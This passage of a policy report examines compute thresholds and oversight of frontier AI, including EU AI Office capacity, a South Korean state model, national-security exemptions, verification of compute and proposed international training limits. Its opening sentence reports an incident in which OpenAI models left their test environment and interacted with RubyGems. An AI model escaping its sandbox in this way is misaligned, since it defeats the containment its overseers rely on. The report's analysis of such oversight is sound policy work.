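Incidents are harder to plan for. OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software, as Soares describes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterward. A few such cases at once could easily occupy the whole safety unit.

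The two units also have new duties that this estimate doesn't count. The Digital Omnibus made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans to add 53 staff, partly for this work.

Finding qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than creating posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though it has since appointed the adviser. Transformer puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, enough to rent the chips for two or three training runs of 10^25 FLOP. It puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at £100 million, but the institute isn't a regulator and tests companies' models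 by agreement.

The American states have chosen a lighter system that needs fewer staff. In California, companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general handles enforcement. Neither office has a counterpart to the EU's evaluation unit. This system can handle many more models because it examines few of them closely.

### Where the duties stop when a state trains a model

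Under the scope clause in INNOQ's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. A foreign government that trains a model and keeps it within its own country therefore has no duties under the Act, even if the training passes 10^25 FLOP.

A second limit is the security exemption in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, which applies to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies regardless of who carries out the work, so a private contractor working for a defense ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry. A system that serves both an intelligence agency and a tax office is not exempt, because it is not used exclusively for those purposes.

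The exemption mentions AI systems, whereas the compute threshold applies to models. This difference is unlikely to matter in practice, because the same article does not affect member states' powers over national security, and a defense ministry that never supplies its model to anyone has not placed it on the market. A strict reader could still argue that a ministry's general-purpose model is covered.

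artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption by pointing to the EU treaties and to public international law, which governs defense policy. But international law has no rule about training compute, so the exemption leaves military training runs without any limit. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it fits badly with existing EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A court might therefore narrow it, but probably only after years of litigation.

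The Act's coverage of civilian use inside a government is less clear. Under Recital 97, a developer has no model duties if it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A ministry that used its own model only to summarize its files would probably qualify, but it would not if it also used the model to decide on benefits.

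Whether South Korea's planned frontier project crosses the country's own threshold of 10^26 FLOP could depend on how efficiently it uses its chips. Suppose the new venture trains one model on all 10,000 Rubin chips for 100 days. At 40% utilization, the run would use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and cross the threshold. It would use only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the 21% utilization that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1. A less efficient team could therefore avoid the duty that applies above the threshold, even with the same chips and schedule.

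If the model crosses the compute threshold and meets the decree's other criteria, the venture has to assess and reduce the model's risks. The science ministry enforces this law. It also runs the national model program, and the government would own shares in the venture. An official who found a serious problem would have to recommend delaying the ministry's own flagship project. The maximum fine for ignoring a corrective order is 30 million won (about $22,000), while the planned investment is $3.5 billion.

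The model's duties in Europe depend on what the venture does with it, even though it used 14 times the EU's threshold.

| Use of the model | Duty in South Korea | Duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Public services at home | Risk management, under the science ministry | None |
| Defense or intelligence only | None | None |
| Paid access for European customers | Risk management | All systemic-risk duties |
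| Free weights, with no restrictions | Risk management | Probably all systemic-risk duties |
| Free weights, with a license that excludes the EU | Risk management | None for the venture, but a European firm that builds the model into a product may become its provider |

In California, the duties that apply to the same model depend on who controls the venture. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates, so a venture controlled by SK Telecom would meet it immediately and take on the heaviest duties. A venture controlled by the ministry would have almost no revenue and take on only the lighter duties.

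A European government would face stricter rules than a Korean one if it offered its model to the public, because the EU's AI Act counts public authorities as providers. A ministry has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, about the cost of renting the chips for one 10^25 FLOP training run. The EU also has a conflict of interest like South Korea's, because it would help pay for the gigafactories where a joint European model would train, and the Commission would supervise that model.

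The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom she interviewed, sees no clear consensus on this, because the Act is product law and depends on a product reaching the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing. For a company, this uncertainty lasts a few months, until the model goes on sale, but for a government it could be permanent, because the government may never sell its model.

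Only about two of the 11 state-backed actors expected to cross 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2031 would be based in the EU, if a third of the smaller national programs are there. The EU could supervise the others only if they chose to offer their models in Europe.

### The dispute over compute as a measure

The researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will cover the wrong models. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at run time can make a small model more capable than a larger one. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

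In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for a narrower purpose. They wanted regulators to use compute, which developers know before training begins, as a first filter for models that deserve closer review. Regulators would then base safety requirements on the findings of that review.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no consensus on the question. Some researchers accept well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk. But later policy work has mostly moved toward Heim and Koessler's position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone and concludes that it may work best as a low-effort initial filter. It also objects that training compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model,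 an objection that Hooker's critics rarely answer. Ansari also calls thresholds a useful pre-screen, not a system for governing models after training.

Since most agree that compute is only a filter, the main question is whether it misses too much. A miss is more serious than a false alarm, which takes a regulator perhaps a few weeks and the developer some paperwork, because nobody then looks at the model. Misses have become more common as models below 10^25 FLOP have overtaken older ones above it. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tune a smaller trained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computation at run time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which has grown in importance compared with the pre-training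 that early rules focused on.

*The Closing Window* gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Building a dangerous model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models below the threshold must be harmless. The second condition probably failed in 2026, when GLM-5.3 wrote working browser exploits. The first still holds for training a new model at 10^26 FLOP, but not for adapting a downloaded one.

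Hooker therefore makes the stronger case about capability, while Heim and Koessler make the stronger case about timing. Timing matters more when the developer is a government than when it is a company, because a regulator that misses a company's training run can still act when the model goes on sale. If a ministry keeps its model secret, the chips and the training run may be the only warning other countries get.

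The difficulty of verifying compute use also weakens oversight based on thresholds, whoever is right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on developers' own figures and that no jurisdiction it covers has an independent technical way to check them. In a November open letter, which Uuk summarizes, researchers and several organizations asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Near the threshold, outside estimates are too imprecise to replace an inspection.

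### What different rules would catch

Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be the simplest way to reduce the workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cut the number of covered models at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. But the number of state-backed actors expected to cross by 2031 would fall from 11 to four, and the rule would miss more of the cheap, capable models that already cause most of the problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more sensible procedure, in which regulators can revise the threshold quickly and use capability tests on known models to set it, which could mean lowering it.

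A frontier-relative threshold would keep the number of new covered models at about 15 a year. Fully evaluating all of them would take about 30 people, fewer than the safety unit already has. For a regulator worried mainly about the most capable private models, this is the best of the compute-based options. But it would exempt nearly all governments, since the middle forecast has only 0.3 state-backed actors within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2036. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers have stopped publishing.

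Capability tests would catch distilled and adapted models regardless of how much compute went into them, but they can only start once a model exists, and they cost far more than checking a training compute figure. A government can refuse access to a secret model. However, most national model projects have released their weights or promised to, and any competent institute could test a released model without permission. Testing is therefore the only option that already reaches many state-backed models.

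Rules based on the developer's size or spending would avoid arguments about individual models. The California report calls such general thresholds undesirable at present. Revenue is a particularly bad measure for state-backed developers. Aramco exceeds any plausible limit because it sells oil, while a government laboratory with thousands of chips may have no revenue. Spending on AI would be a better measure, since South Korea's $3.5 billion would exceed any reasonable limit, but a spending limit would miss developers that adapt open models for a few million dollars.

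Reporting by chip sellers and cloud companies has the widest coverage, because the duty falls on the supplier and the buyer can't claim an exemption. It would reveal a large cluster before training starts, even one owned by a defense ministry. However, a seller knows how many chips it delivered but not how the buyer uses them. President Biden's revoked executive order took a similar approach and assumed that cloud companies could recognize large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls that assumption untested.

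The difficulty is again the number of reports. The roughly 55 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026 could fill at most 19,000 clusters large enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 1,900 large enough for 10^26. If chip production follows the middle path, the maximum for 10^26 would rise to about 170,000 by 2036. The real numbers will be much lower because companies concentrate their chips in large sites, but a reporting limit that is useful now would still have to rise several times over the decade.

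| Rule | Catches | Misses | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised to 10^26 | Large private developers | Efficient models and most national ones | Only if they offer the model in the EU |
| Frontier-relative threshold | About 15 leading models a year | Almost every national model | Hardly ever |
| Capability tests | Dangerous models of any size | Secret models, and models still in training | No, but released models need no consent |
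| Size or spending of the developer | Big companies and costly programs | Cheap adaptation; a revenue test also misses laboratories | Only if the law names public bodies |
| Reports from chip sellers and clouds | Large clusters, whoever owns them | The purpose of the cluster; chips that states make themselves | Indirectly, through suppliers |

These rules work better in combination. A regulator could use sellers' reports to locate large clusters, a fairly low compute threshold to identify the models trained on them, and tests to determine which models need attention. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests studying hybrids of this kind, based on both compute and evaluation results. A hybrid would still not cover military models, since no country's regulator has authority over another country's army.

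### Training limits that states agree on

If domestic law can't bind foreign governments, the alternative is an agreement between them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international limits, four of which set numerical limits. The table converts their limits on computing speed into numbers of H100s. A training run or cluster would be illegal above the "ban" figure and would need a license or monitoring above the "license" figure.

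| Proposal | Training ban | Training license | Cluster ban | Cluster license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

A limit on clusters helps enforce a limit on training because it determines how long a violation would take. At 40% utilization, the largest cluster that Miotti would allow would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. The largest cluster under Aguirre's proposal would need less than ten months.

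These limits would have very different effects on national programs. At least ten of the twelve national models listed earlier used more than 10^24 FLOP, so Scher's ban would have prohibited the Swiss, Spanish and Japanese models along with the American ones. Miotti's limit on clusters would make Germany's JUPITER illegal, though not Britain's Isambard-AI. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not affect any known national model, and only about seven state-backed actors are expected to have enough chips to exceed it by the end of 2031. An agreement at that level would need signatures from only a few governments with their own programs, but those few include the governments least likely to sign.

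The lower limits would also be very hard to check. If all the world's chips were in clusters of 16 H100s, there would be more than three million clusters. The limits are this low because a developer could spread one large run over many small sites. *The Closing Window* suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or using intelligence agencies. It concedes that a competent adversary might get around the internet checks. A state has more ways to hide such traffic than a company does. Lowering the limit further would also make inspections more intrusive.

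### An inspection agency and conditions on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check that each country's regulator does its job, first through shared model evaluations and later through data center audits. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, which auditors could detect without seeing any of the data.

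Belfield assumes that the largest runs need so much hardware that the agency can concentrate on five to ten big companies. He also says the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms became far more efficient, which has happened to some extent, or if training could spread over many sites. In the middle forecast, about 35 state-backed actors, besides private developers, will have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP by 2036, though only about nine will have completed one.

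The number of sites is probably a better measure of the agency's workload than the number of actors. The IAEA inspects roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. At most 1,900 clusters could do a run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, which is close enough to the IAEA's total that an agency of similar size could just about manage today. In 2031 the maximum would be about 38,000, which is more than such an agency could inspect.

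If the agency inspected only sites that could train a model with a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, it would never have more than 500 to inspect, because each such site needs 0.2% of the world's chips. An agency the size of the IAEA could easily inspect them all, but it would rarely visit a national program. This approach therefore suits the leading American and Chinese developers. The 35 governments and state-owned companies would need a lighter arrangement, such as yearly declarations with a few random visits.

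To make states join, Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that accept the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. It would start with a registry that gives each chip a number, then add random audits and eventually features built into the chips. This is easier than in the nuclear case because the supply chain has fewer companies. Belfield counts six to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of AI chip production.

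This is the only proposal here with a strong means of enforcement, and the number of actors would not be an obstacle. Of the 76 candidate actors in the forecast, 69 are outside the United States and China, and nearly all of those depend on American chips. The United States already reviews many of their purchases one by one, so it would mainly have to add safety conditions to licenses that now concern China and the diversion of chips.

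But a condition on new chips wouldn't cover the chips that governments already own. At least nine national programs have enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the agreement would come too late for that threshold. It could still affect runs of 10^27 FLOP, because hardly any government has the hardware for them. The agreement would also weaken after 2030 if Huawei began to export chips in quantity. And it can't bind the United States or China, which make their own chips, so other states would have to accept inspections that those two countries could exempt themselves from.

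### The Manchester Compact and the politics of refusal

Britain has proposed something much looser, a "Manchester Compact" that it wants to agree on during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the compact as four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The statement includes no compute limit, inspectorate or penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

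A pact without numerical thresholds can take any number of signatories, since nobody has to count or inspect anything. But the G20 only partly covers the governments that back AI training. It includes the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and South Korea, but not the UAE, which is the government most likely in the forecast to cross 10^26 FLOP by 2031, or Switzerland, which came close to 10^25 with Apertus. The guardrails are also written with companies in mind, so the final text would have to state that "developers" include governments in order to cover national programs.

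For smaller states, the most useful part may be Britain's offer to open the institute's expertise to other countries. A ministry without evaluators could have its model tested by a foreign body that has no stake in the project, which would ease the conflict of interest in places like South Korea. The ministry would have to trust Britain with the model, so this is plausible for a public-service model and very unlikely for a military one.

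The British government wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Canada is pressing for a global board on AI safety, and its AI minister said on 3 December that the need was urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The open letter to EU leaders asked them to support the Canadian plan.

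| Proposal | Number of actors it could handle | Main reason for a state to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Verified ban at 10^27 FLOP | Leading companies and about seven state-backed actors in 2031 | It freezes the existing order or ends a military program |
| Verified ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP | Too many sites to inspect | It ends the country's national model |
| Inspection agency | Up to about 1,300 sites, if it is as large as the IAEA | Inspectors would see military and commercial secrets |
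| Conditions on chip imports | All 69 candidates outside the United States and China | It deepens dependence on Washington |
| Manchester Compact | Any number | Few, because it costs little to sign |

Leaders and latecomers would refuse for different reasons. Leaders would have to give up an advantage and let inspectors into their most valuable data centers. Latecomers would see a limit on training as a way to keep them behind, much as many states without nuclear weapons resent a treaty that lets five countries keep theirs. Governments would be especially hard to persuade to accept conditions on chips after the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, because those that started national programs to escape American control would have to accept more of it.

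The largest obstacle at present is the American government. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that twenty countries called for stronger oversight at the United Nations in September, while the United States rejected any push to regulate AI. President Trump also vehemently opposed calls for action from the heads of leading AI companies (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). The EU hopes for a better reception since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Uuk relays a report that it has renewed its push for a global pact. Congress could enact reporting rules for chip sellers with the president's signature, or with a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. But it can't negotiate a treaty, so an agreement with inspections or chip conditions will probably have to wait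 at least until a new president takes office in January 2029.
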